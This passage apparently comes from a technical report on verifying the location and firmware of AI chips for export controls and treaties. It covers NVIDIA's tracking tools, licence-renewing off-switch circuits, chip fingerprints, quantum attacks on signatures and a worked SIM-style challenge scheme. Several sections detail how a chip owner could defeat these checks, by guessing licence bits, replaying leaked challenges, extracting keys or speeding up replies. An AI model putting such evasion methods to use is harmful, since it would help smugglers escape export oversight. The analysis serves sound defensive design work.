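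That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

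Foster supports the bill, and NVIDIA never put this in writing or responded to requests to confirm it. But NVIDIA announced its own location checks less than three weeks later, which makes it hard to argue that no form of tracking is feasible.

Supporters are trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of chip bills that committee members want to include. Politico called this "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress was still negotiating.

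### NVIDIA's order to overseas cloud companies

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. It gave possible smuggling and diversion as the reason, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. NVIDIA is also appointing a compliance chief to report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

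NVIDIA had already taken a smaller step in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

Fleet Intelligence uses server status data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By one estimate, NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million such chips in 2023, so 100,000 would be about 2.5% of that year's shipments. Because the order applies to neoclouds, it would also miss a smuggler who posed as another kind of business.

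### Who does the checking

These systems and proposals place the verifier's role in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who checks the chip | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's attestation | The customer renting the chip, through the server's main processor | NVIDIA's certificates and reference values |
| CSET's preferred ping system | A third party certified by the US export agency | Its own landmarks and the secrecy of the chip's key |
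| Chip Security Act, March 2026 text | Companies, by a method that the Commerce Department chooses | The chosen method, such as audits or pings |
| Fleet Intelligence | NVIDIA | Status data and delays from the customer's servers |

CSET wants an outside body to run the landmarks because a chipmaker that ran them would profit from the sales it was supposed to police. Avellar lists three possible verifiers: the export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS); the exporting company; or an outside auditor accredited by BIS. BIS has no accreditation scheme yet and lacks the money and technology to do all the work itself. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also describes verification as the companies' duty.

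None of these arrangements gives a foreign regulator a role in checking chips. IAPS's 2024 proposal could include one, because it uses "regulator" to mean any party with an interest in verifying chips. A country that hosts a data centre might want to check the chips itself, for example to show Washington that local companies had not diverted them. It would currently have to rely on the word of NVIDIA, an exporter or a US agency.

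On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

### Checks for a treaty

Researchers who study AI treaties start from the assumption that countries do not trust each other. The United States might accept NVIDIA's word about an NVIDIA chip, but China might not, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a verifier may distrust both a chip's designer and its manufacturer. Either could have leaked the chip's keys or built in a way to bypass the check.

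The report therefore expresses doubt about relying on today's chips alone and proposes separate devices that both countries have examined. One kind would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and another would measure power use. The countries would agree on a simple, public design, scan the finished devices for additions and take a random sample apart. Each country could then have some confidence in the devices without trusting the other's chip industry, though nobody has yet built or tested many of the necessary parts.

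*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simpler option that countries could use immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. The countries would have to let the inspectors in, whereas a remote check could reveal only a chip's general location.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties most need, such as meters that count a chip's calculations, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He rates physical inspections as usable now and software-based pings as a near-term option. He also thinks treaty hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof.

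### Chips that share a secret with an authority

In the designs described so far, the chip proves something with a private key that nobody else holds. The closest published design to a SIM card's long-term key is in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie. It would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation and stop performing it unless an authority kept renewing the block's licence:

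1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority.
2. The authority uses its key to make a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the licence and adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

Here the chip challenges the authority, whereas in SIM authentication the phone network challenges the card. The exchange lets the chip confirm that the authority has approved its use, but it does not let an inspector identify the chip or locate it.

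A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip around them.

Petrie's main design uses signatures, but he suggests adding some blocks with shared keys in case quantum computers or new mathematics break the signatures. Each of these blocks would hold a 256-bit key in antifuses, tiny links in the circuit that the manufacturer can set once and never change. The authority would keep a copy of the key and use it with AES-256, a standard cipher, to make licences.

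If each of a million chips had 1,000 such blocks, the authority's key file would take up only 32 gigabytes. But anyone who stole it could issue licences for all the blocks, just as someone who stole a home network's key database could impersonate any of its SIM cards.

### A licence made of secret bits

Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. The manufacturer gives each block 10,000 random bits and the authority a copy. A valid licence consists of the bits at 50 positions determined by the block's random number. An attacker who knows none of the bits has one chance in 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, of guessing a licence.

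Each licence reveals up to 50 more bits to anyone watching. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 100 × 50 = 5,000 bits, or half the secret. The next licence would then need about 25 bits that the attacker does not know. Those bits have 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible combinations. The block allows one guess per second, so trying them all would take 388 days, which matches Petrie's estimate of about a year.

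The estimate makes two simplifications, with opposite effects. Randomly chosen positions overlap, so 100 licences would reveal only about 3,940 different bits. The next licence would then need about 30 unknown bits, and trying every combination of them would take 34 years.

But 30 is only an average. Some random numbers pick mostly bits the attacker has already seen, and one with 15 unknown bits needs at most 32,768 guesses, or about nine hours at one guess a second. If the block picks new positions after every wrong guess, these easy cases let an attacker guessing at that rate succeed after a little over two years on average.

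The average time also drops quickly as more bits leak. After about 138 licences, the attacker knows half the secret and needs about three weeks on average. A chip loses its allowance when it restarts, so frequent restarts use up licences faster. If the block instead kept the same positions after a wrong guess, the attacker could restart the chip until an easy set of positions came up.

One correct guess would keep a single block working for about a month, and the attacker would have to repeat the work for each of the other blocks. The authority could also limit how many licences it issued for each chip, or the manufacturer could give each block more secret bits.

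### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between them, rather than by a stored key. If a test program can measure these differences, the chip needs no stored secret that a thief could extract.

Their program makes the many processing units inside a chip race to increase a shared counter thousands of times. The order in which the units win forms the chip's fingerprint, and it depends partly on physical differences between chips. A starting number, called a seed, determines which parts of each unit race and how long they wait first, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed.

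Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many seeds and record the fingerprint each seed produces. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of these seeds, compare the returned fingerprint with the recorded one and time the reply. Each seed could be used only once, because the owner could record the fingerprint and replay it.

This resembles a GSM home network's batch of ready-made challenges and answers. An inspector could receive one pair at a time and would learn nothing that worked for the next check. But a home network can always compute more answers from the long-term key, whereas here the recorded seeds eventually run out. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. At the eight recordings per seed that Tee and Happel used, and 2.9 seconds per recording, the manufacturer would need about 100 minutes to record each chip before selling it.

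The researchers tested the program on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips rented from a cloud company. They ran it 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. This is promising for a first test, but a real scheme would have to distinguish among far more chips. The researchers also haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay stable after transport, restarts and temperature changes.

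Timing is a harder problem because this program runs for 2.9 seconds, whereas a signed reply takes little computing. If an owner made the program run 1% faster, the chip would save 29 milliseconds. A signal can travel 4,350 kilometres and back in that time, so the owner could move the chip that much farther from the landmark without changing the total reply time. Tee and Happel recognise the general danger and mention overclocking (running a chip faster than its rated speed) as one way to exploit it. A verifier could instead use the fingerprint only to identify the chip and time a separate signed reply, but the location check would then depend on a stored key again.

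## What a quantum computer would break in phones and in AI chips

AI chips prove their identity with signatures, whereas SIM cards use a shared key. A large quantum computer would break the signatures now in use but could not practically find the shared key. Nobody has built such a machine. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest processors at about 1,000 to 1,200 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and these processors make too many errors to break codes. But AI chips can stay in service for years with keys that nobody can replace, so designers have to consider the threat before such a machine exists.

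### Shor's algorithm

A public key contains enough information to work out the private key. Signatures are safe only because the calculation would take an ordinary computer far too long. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do this calculation quickly, by looking for a repeating pattern.

RSA, a widely used signature scheme, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. A small example shows how a repeating pattern can reveal the factors of 21. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 6. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2³, or 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21.

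Real RSA numbers have about 600 digits, so the pattern is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can work on all the powers together in a combined state called a superposition. Reading that state directly would give only one random remainder. Before reading the state, Shor's algorithm applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most outcomes cancel out and leaves those that reveal the pattern's length.

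In elliptic-curve signatures, the private key is a number, d, and the public key, Q, is the sum of d copies of a fixed point, G, on a curve. As Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, a quantum computer calculates aG − bQ for many values of a and b in superposition. Suppose d is 3, so that Q = 3G. Raising a by 3 and b by 1 then adds 3G and subtracts 3G, so the result stays the same. The quantum computer is used to find this repetition, which reveals d.

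### How large the machine would have to be

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a useful quantum computer would combine many of them into each logical qubit, which is much more reliable. In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers and their co-authors estimated that 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. They withheld the design but published a cryptographic proof that they had one of that size (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*).

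Other groups have made estimates for different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers atoms held in place by lasers. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) covers a superconducting circuit that resists one of the two main kinds of error. IonQ modelled trapped ions, which it uses in its own computers.

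| Estimate | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time to break one 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting | Fewer than 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 29,588 | About an hour |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | 20,000 | Under 26 days |

Each estimate comes largely from people building the hardware it describes, and some of the estimates assume better components than exist. For example, Pappalardo and colleagues assume that one kind of error almost never happens, at a rate far lower than anyone has measured.

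*Quantum Horizon* cites a 2022 estimate that breaking such a key within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits, and attributes much of the fall in estimates since then to better algorithms.

AI is now helping to improve those algorithms. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes an open competition in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents worked on the slowest step, adding points on the curve. They measured each design by multiplying its number of logical qubits by its number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive quantum operations. By July 2026 they had cut this product by 86% from the starting design, to less than half of Google's figure, although the two designs are not strictly comparable.

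Guang and colleagues instead split the calculation into 102 shorter runs. By the same measure, the largest run needs 3.87 times less than a leading earlier design, though the total work is 8.79 times greater. A machine that can run only briefly without errors could therefore become useful sooner.

Long and colleagues cite a forecast that a 256-bit key will be broken between 2027 and 2033, under stated assumptions about hardware. They also report that NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed phasing out the weaker of today's public-key methods after 2030 and banning all of them after 2035.

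### Grover's algorithm

Shor's algorithm does not help find a SIM card's long-term key, K, because K has no matching public key and nobody knows of a repeating pattern in the card's answers that would reveal it. An attacker who has recorded a challenge and its answer can only guess keys until one produces that answer.

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm speeds up this guessing. The quantum computer starts with every key equally likely. Each step marks the key that gives the right answer and slightly raises its probability. For N possible keys, the right one is almost certain to appear after about 0.785 × √N steps. A 128-bit key would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, while an ordinary computer would need 3.4 × 10³⁸ guesses to try every key.

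This is why people sometimes say that a quantum computer reduces a 128-bit key to the strength of a 64-bit one, though that overstates the loss because Grover's algorithm is harder to divide among many machines than ordinary guessing.

Suppose there are a million possible keys. One ordinary computer needs up to a million guesses, while 100 computers sharing the search need up to 10,000 each, which makes it 100 times faster. One quantum computer needs about 785 steps. If 100 quantum computers each search 10,000 keys, they need about 79 steps each, so the search is only 10 times faster and takes 10 times as much total work. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is no better way to divide the work.

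In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda applies this to AES-128, the cipher MILENAGE is built on. He assumes that each step takes 232 consecutive operations of one microsecond each, so one machine would need about 107 million years. Finishing in ten years would require a 10.7-million-fold speed-up, and therefore about 114 trillion machines (10.7 million squared). Valsorda gets 140 trillion because he rounds to powers of two. Each machine would need 724 logical qubits and have to run for the full ten years without failing.

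These circuits have also improved. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers cut NIST's original estimate of the number of operations by a factor of about 8,000. Even if Valsorda's figure for the number of machines fell by the same factor, the attack would still take 17 billion machines.

AI has not found a way around Zalka's limit. *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2* (Karagiannis, 2026) uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the arithmetic that follows from the limit. It also finds that new search methods an AI system discovered give no advantage against a single key.

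An attacker might settle for the key of any one of a million chips. In an idealised model with a time limit, this could reduce the number of machines needed by a factor of up to a million. Karagiannis warns that the model ignores the work of comparing each guess with all the targets. The reduction also assumes that every chip has answered the same challenge, so a key authority could largely prevent it by sending each chip a different challenge.

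According to Valsorda, NIST and Germany's cybersecurity agency both still accept 128-bit AES keys. The US rules for national security systems require 256 bits, which he attributes to a general preference for one very high security level. A new scheme for AI chips could use 256-bit keys with little extra overhead and avoid the argument over whether 128 bits are enough.

### What would fail in a phone network

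3GPP's 5G standard allows K to be 128 or 256 bits long. The session keys should also withstand a quantum computer, because phones and networks derive them from K with one-way functions. A 256-bit session key derived from a 128-bit K is no stronger than K, since an attacker could guess K instead.

Other parts of the network are less secure against a quantum computer. ETSI's *3GPP Cryptographic Inventory* (2026) lists 20 protocols and functions in 5G, many of which use public keys.

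| Part of the phone system | How it is protected | What a quantum attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and session keys | Shared key, K | Nothing practical, as far as anyone knows |
| Concealed subscriber number | Elliptic-curve encryption | Identify an operator's customers from radio traffic |
| Links between operators | Certificates and public-key exchange | Read session keys or pose as an operator |
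| eSIM download | Certificates and elliptic-curve key exchange | Recover K from a recorded download |

A home network's customers all encrypt their subscriber numbers with the same public key, which is stored on their SIM cards. An attacker who ran Shor's algorithm once on that key could therefore decrypt all of their numbers, including those in traffic recorded earlier. The attacker could then track customers but could not answer an authentication challenge on their behalf.

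The links between operators carry session keys. An attacker could record the traffic on these links and over the radio now, then decrypt both once a quantum computer exists. With forged certificates, the attacker could also insert messages into the links, which a visited network could accept as real. The home network's check of the phone's answer would still work, because it depends only on the secret key K.

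A key authority for AI chips could protect its link to each inspector with a separate shared key, delivered by hand. Forty governments would need only forty keys.

An eSIM is a SIM chip that can download an operator's subscription, including K, over the internet. Under the GSMA's system, the chip and the operator's server use elliptic curves to agree on an encryption key for the download. Someone who recorded the download could later break that exchange with a quantum computer and read K. A shared key is therefore safe from quantum computers only if the method used to deliver it is too. A key authority for AI chips could avoid sending keys over a network by having couriers carry them from the factory on encrypted storage devices.

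### Replacing the weak parts

3GPP is still studying the replacements. In a February 2026 draft, it leaves certificates and the protocols that protect links between operators to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains them (3GPP, 2026). 3GPP itself would fix the encryption of subscriber numbers and a key exchange used by emergency services.

The draft lists 16 proposals for protecting subscriber numbers. Some combine elliptic curves with a newer method, so an attacker would have to break both. Three use shared keys, which is difficult because the home network has to know whose key to use before it can decrypt the customer's number. Another uses pseudonyms.

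The IETF has finished the certificate formats for two post-quantum signature schemes, but the draft lists their use in TLS as unfinished. The draft also cites the GSMA's post-quantum cryptography guidelines for operators, which are in their second version.

6G could include post-quantum cryptography from the start. 3GPP completed its study of 6G requirements in March 2026 and is now working on the technical studies. Critical Communications Review (2026) reported the same month that 3GPP's security group was making progress on post-quantum cryptography. But the 6G standard does not exist yet, and operators will keep older networks running long after it does.

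### What would fail in an AI chip

NVIDIA's H100 signs its attestation reports with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. Babbush and colleagues' design needs about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the key, so it would need roughly 1,700 to break the H100's key, compared with 1,200 for a 256-bit key. The longer key would delay an attacker who could keep enlarging the machine, but would not stop them.

The attacker would not need to open the chip, because its certificate contains the public key.

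NVIDIA's own signing keys would be a better target than the keys in individual chips. Breaking the keys of 100,000 chips one at a time would take more than 11 years at an hour per key. Breaking the one key at the top of NVIDIA's certificate chain would let an attacker certify any number of nonexistent chips, and breaking NVIDIA's firmware-signing key would let the attacker make a real chip run firmware that gives false reports about itself.

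The random challenge and the firmware fingerprints would remain sound, since neither depends on public keys. NVIDIA would have to replace the signatures, but chips already in service might lack the hardware to use new ones securely.

Forged signatures are a less urgent problem than encrypted data recorded now and decrypted later. A quantum computer built in 2033 could not change the result of a 2028 inspection. But it could cast doubt on signed reports from 2028 that were first produced as evidence in 2033, unless the inspectors had stored dated copies securely.

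### Signatures that should survive

Some digital signatures should resist quantum computers too, so a shared key is not the only protection. In 2024 NIST published standards for two kinds, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Anyone can check these signatures without a secret, as they can with today's signatures.

ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows a fast quantum method for solving them, but researchers have studied their use in cryptography for less time than ciphers such as AES. Valsorda says many users choose larger versions than they need, in case attacks on lattices improve slightly.

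Hash-based signatures, such as SLH-DSA, need only a secure hash function. The simplest version, from the 1970s, works like this for a message of one bit:

1. The signer chooses two secret random numbers and publishes their hashes as the public key.
2. To sign a 0, the signer reveals the first number. To sign a 1, the signer reveals the second.
3. Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare the result with the public key.

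A forger would have to reverse the hash. Karagiannis cites an estimate that reversing SHA-256 with a single quantum search would take about 2¹⁵⁴ error-correction cycles.

To sign a longer message, the signer hashes it to 256 bits and uses a pair of secret numbers for each bit. Each set of pairs can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and let a forger combine them. A hash tree joins many one-time public keys into one short key. A tree with ten levels supports 1,024 signatures, enough to check a chip weekly for almost 20 years.

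The chip must keep count of which one-time keys it has used. In 3G, a home network whose counter falls back to an earlier value can resynchronise with the card, but a chip whose counter fell back could sign twice with the same one-time key, which might let its owner forge a report. An owner with physical access might try to cause this by cutting the power at the right moment. SLH-DSA needs no counter, but its signatures are larger and slower to make.

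| Method | Size of proof | Size of public key | Who can check it | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 16 bytes | None | Holders of the shared key, or someone with a prepared answer | None in practice |
| 256-bit elliptic-curve signature | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Anyone | Unsafe once a large quantum computer exists |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | Anyone | None in practice |
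| SLH-DSA, smallest signatures | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | Anyone | None in practice |
| LMS, a hash-tree scheme, with ten levels | About 1,450 bytes | 56 bytes | Anyone | 1,024 signatures |

A few thousand bytes would hardly matter to a data centre, but speed could matter more for ping-based location verification. An ordinary processor computes a MAC in about a microsecond and an ML-DSA signature in a fraction of a millisecond, but the SLH-DSA version in the table takes roughly 200 milliseconds. An owner who made that calculation 10% faster would save 20 milliseconds, enough for the chip to be 3,000 kilometres farther away and still reply on time.

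In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way to separate the timed reply from the signature. In one version, the chip generates a random temporary key and uses it to send a quick MAC of the landmark's challenge. It then reveals the key in a signed message, which can arrive later. A computer near the landmark could not have made the quick reply, because only the chip knew the key at that point. Slow signatures are therefore not a decisive reason to prefer shared keys.

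Shared keys still have an advantage where a chip needs thousands of tiny checking circuits, as in the design that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes. If each of 10,000 blocks needed its own licence, MACs would take 160 kilobytes per chip and LMS signatures about 14.5 megabytes. Even 14.5 megabytes is manageable, and blocks that checked signatures would hold no secret for a thief to extract.

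A country might also prefer a shared key because it limits who can check its chips. Anyone can use a leaked signed report to confirm that a particular chip answered, but someone without the key can't verify a leaked MAC. This also makes a MAC poor evidence in a dispute.

A shared key is most useful as a backup. A chip could send a 16-byte MAC along with its ML-DSA signature. A forger would then have to break the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA and obtain the shared key from the chip or the key authority.

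## A SIM-style check of an AI chip, worked through

The scheme below illustrates how a SIM-style check of AI chips could combine parts from several phone standards. It takes batches of ready-made vectors from 3G, the hashed answer and the verifier's name from 5G, and a separate key for each verifier from the methods that give an electricity company its own key to a meter.

In a footnote to its 2024 proposal, IAPS says that chip checks could draw on the authentication protocols of 4G and 5G phone networks, but it does not work out how. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes making each AI chip a 5G subscriber, with a radio inside the chip's package. That is closer to a SIM-style check than *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, which covers only software. But the chip and the regulator use public-key cryptography to agree on a separate key for authenticating the chip's location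 replies, rather than relying on the phone company's copy of the 5G key.

### From the factory to the first answer

Suppose a scheme covers 100,000 chips, and an inspector with the official name SG-1 runs a landmark in Singapore.

1. The factory writes a random 256-bit key, K, into each chip and gives the key authority a copy, listed under the chip's serial number. The keys could sit in antifuses, as in the shared-key circuits that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes. All 100,000 keys would take up 3.2 megabytes.
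2. SG-1 sends the authority a signed request for vectors for certain chips. The authority checks that the sender may use the name SG-1.
3. For each vector, the authority picks a random challenge, RAND, and the chip's next sequence number, SQN. From these it computes a tag, an answer, a hash of the answer and a key for the inspector.
4. The authority keeps the answer and sends SG-1 the rest.
5. When SG-1 wants to check the chip, it sends the chip its name, the challenge, the sequence number and the tag.
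6. The chip checks the tag and the sequence number, then computes the answer and returns it.
7. SG-1 hashes the answer and compares the result with the hash it already holds.
8. SG-1 forwards the answer to the authority, which compares it with its own copy and records the check.

The formulas are simpler than in 5G, because a new chip does not have to reuse the functions on older SIM cards:

TAG = MAC(K, "challenge" ‖ SQN ‖ SETTINGS ‖ RAND ‖ NAME)

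ANSWER = KDF(K, "answer" ‖ NAME ‖ RAND)

HASH = SHA-256(RAND ‖ ANSWER)

K_I = KDF(K, "inspector key" ‖ NAME ‖ RAND)

NAME is the inspector's name, K_I is the inspector's key, and SETTINGS is a short field for instructions to the chip. The key derivation function could be the standard one in 3GPP's *B.2 Generic key derivation function*, which is HMAC-SHA-256, a keyed version of the SHA-256 hash function.

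Without the labels in quotation marks, ANSWER and K_I would come from the same inputs, and the chip would reveal the inspector's key every time it answered a challenge. 3GPP uses a numerical code for the same purpose as the labels.

The tag covers the inspector's name. Basin and colleagues proposed this fix for 5G, but 3GPP did not adopt it. If SG-1 passed a vector to an inspector elsewhere, who then presented it under their own name, the chip would refuse it. The tag also stops the chip's owner from choosing challenges and collecting the chip's answers, the method researchers used to break COMP128.

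Each vector is 80 bytes long:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Challenge | 16 bytes |
| Sequence number, settings and tag | 16 bytes |
| Hash of the answer | 16 bytes |
| Inspector's key | 32 bytes |

Checking each chip monthly for five years requires 60 vectors per chip, or 6 million in total, which would fill 480 megabytes. Each vector needs four calculations of about a microsecond each, so one processor could make them all in about 24 seconds.

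Unlike 5G, the illustration lets inspectors store vectors for later, so they can work without a live link to the authority. But it also has the same problem as 3G, which is that nobody can withdraw vectors once they are issued.

### Which chip is answering

A correct answer shows that something able to use K responded to a challenge the authority made for SG-1. SG-1 cannot invent the answer, because it holds only the hash.

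Such a check could expose replica servers passed off as real ones. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar recounts the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar suggests checking serial numbers first, then confirming them with a cryptographic check of a powered-on chip.

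A replica without the key could not compute the answer, but a more elaborate replica could forward the challenge over the internet to the real chip in China and return that chip's answer. So even an inspector standing beside the machine would have to time the reply.

A shared key can still be stolen from the chip. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) points out that a device needs secure key storage whether it proves its state with a MAC or a signature. An owner who extracted K could put it in a cheap computer, which would answer every future challenge for that chip under any inspector's name. Giving each chip a different key would at least limit the damage from each extraction to one chip.

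A phone operator may notice a cloned SIM card because two people are using it, perhaps in different countries. A smuggler who copied an AI chip's key would use only the copy to answer checks, so the record would look normal. An inspector would have to ask for the chip itself to catch this. Avellar describes random requests for owners to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office, typically within 24 to 48 hours.

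### Where the chip is

A reply that arrives after 1 millisecond came from at most about 100 kilometres away by optical fibre, or 150 kilometres if the owner can send signals at the full speed of light.

An authority in Washington could not make a useful measurement itself, because Shanghai is closer to Washington than Singapore is. A chip in Shanghai could meet any time limit that a chip in Singapore could. The nearby landmark in Singapore can make the measurement without contacting Washington, because it already holds the challenge and the hash. It times the chip from when it sends the challenge to when the answer arrives.

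The landmark could also request a vector just before each check and get an equally precise measurement. But having vectors in advance lets the landmark run checks while its link to the authority is down, and choose when to run them without telling anyone.

The chip's own calculation adds little uncertainty about its distance. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that their chip would take about 10 microseconds to encrypt and authenticate a reply. Even if an owner could cut that time to zero, they could move the chip only one kilometre farther away without delaying the reply.

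Network delays matter much more, because the landmark has to allow for slow replies from honest chips. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, ordinary 5G needed an allowance of about 39 milliseconds, which they estimated could hide a chip almost 4,000 kilometres away. A low-latency 5G service cut this to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. They simulated one chip on a cell with no other traffic, so a busy cell could need a larger allowance.

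They set the limit so that one honest reply in a thousand would be too late. With 100,000 chips, about 100 honest ones would fail each month. If delays were independent, a second attempt would reduce this to one chip every ten months, and the extra vectors would take up less than half a megabyte over five years.

A single late reply should therefore not trigger a severe penalty. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a rule that permanently disabled a chip after one late reply, it shut down 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. They propose giving each chip a short lease that it renews by passing another check. A chip would be flagged for investigation only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks.

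### If a challenge leaks early

The location test fails if the owner learns the challenges in advance. Suppose an employee at the landmark sells the owner the next 60 challenges for one chip, with their sequence numbers and tags. The owner feeds them to the chip in order, records the 60 answers and stores them on a small computer near the landmark. The owner then ships the chip to Shanghai. Each month the computer returns the correct answer in less than a millisecond, and the authority confirms it.

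The hash does not help, because it only stops people who don't have the chip. The sequence numbers do not help either, because the chip receives each one once and in the right order. Without a trusted clock, the chip cannot detect that a challenge meant for March 2029 has arrived in 2027.

The authority could limit the damage by sending vectors one month at a time, about 8 megabytes for the whole fleet. It could also send the full set in encrypted form and release a decryption key each month.

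The inspector's key offers better protection. SG-1 first sends the challenge without timing the reply, and the chip derives K_I and keeps it inside. SG-1 then makes up a new random number, NONCE, and times the chip's reply to that:

REPLY = MAC(K_I, NONCE)

An owner who saw the original challenge early would gain nothing, because the chip never reveals K_I and nobody knew the new number beforehand. Anyone who stole K_I from the landmark could still answer in the chip's place.

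The inspector's key also makes repeated timed checks easier, since one vector is enough for any number of replies. With prepared answers, running 1,000 timed checks on every chip each month would require 6 billion vectors over five years, which would take up 480 gigabytes.

Signatures avoid this kind of leak. A landmark that times signed replies, as in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), can choose its own random number and stores no secret that would help someone impersonate the chip.

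In either design, whoever controls the landmark can report a false time, as IAPS warns. The authority can confirm the answer later, but it must rely on the landmark's report of when the answer arrived.

### What the chip is running

As with a meter reading, the authority can't prepare an answer that depends on information it doesn't have yet. For firmware, it could partly avoid this by preparing a separate expected answer for each approved version. Allowing five versions would add only 64 bytes to a vector. But if the chipmaker released a security update after the authority had sent the vectors, a legitimate chip that installed it would fail the check. The authority couldn't prepare every possible answer for a log of the chip's work, because the log could contain almost anything.

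With the inspector's key, the chip can authenticate a report whose contents nobody knew in advance:

REPORT_TAG = MAC(K_I, NONCE ‖ REPORT)

SG-1 computes the tag itself, which exposes an altered or replayed report.

*Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) proposes a similar check for electricity meters. The electricity distributor's system sends a meter a random number. The meter condenses its sensitive data into one short fingerprint and returns a tag made with a shared key. The distributor keeps a copy of the meter's own key, whereas SG-1 would hold only a key derived for SG-1. An AI chip could condense a long activity log in the same way, and the inspector could ask for particular entries and check them against the fingerprint.

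The firmware must not be able to use K or K_I directly, because unapproved firmware could then report the fingerprint of an approved version. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) notes that, without hardware support, nobody can currently guarantee that malware cannot reach the key. The chip would therefore need a protected circuit to measure the firmware and make the tag.

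Reporting on workloads would require additional hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which could verify claims such as how much computing went into training a model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that its security blocks could log the computations they allow. The inspector's key could authenticate these reports, but it could not correct a log that the chip had recorded wrongly.

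SG-1 could also use K_I to forge a report. To prevent this, the chip could add a second tag, made with K, that SG-1 could neither make nor check. In a dispute, SG-1 would send the report and the second tag to the authority.

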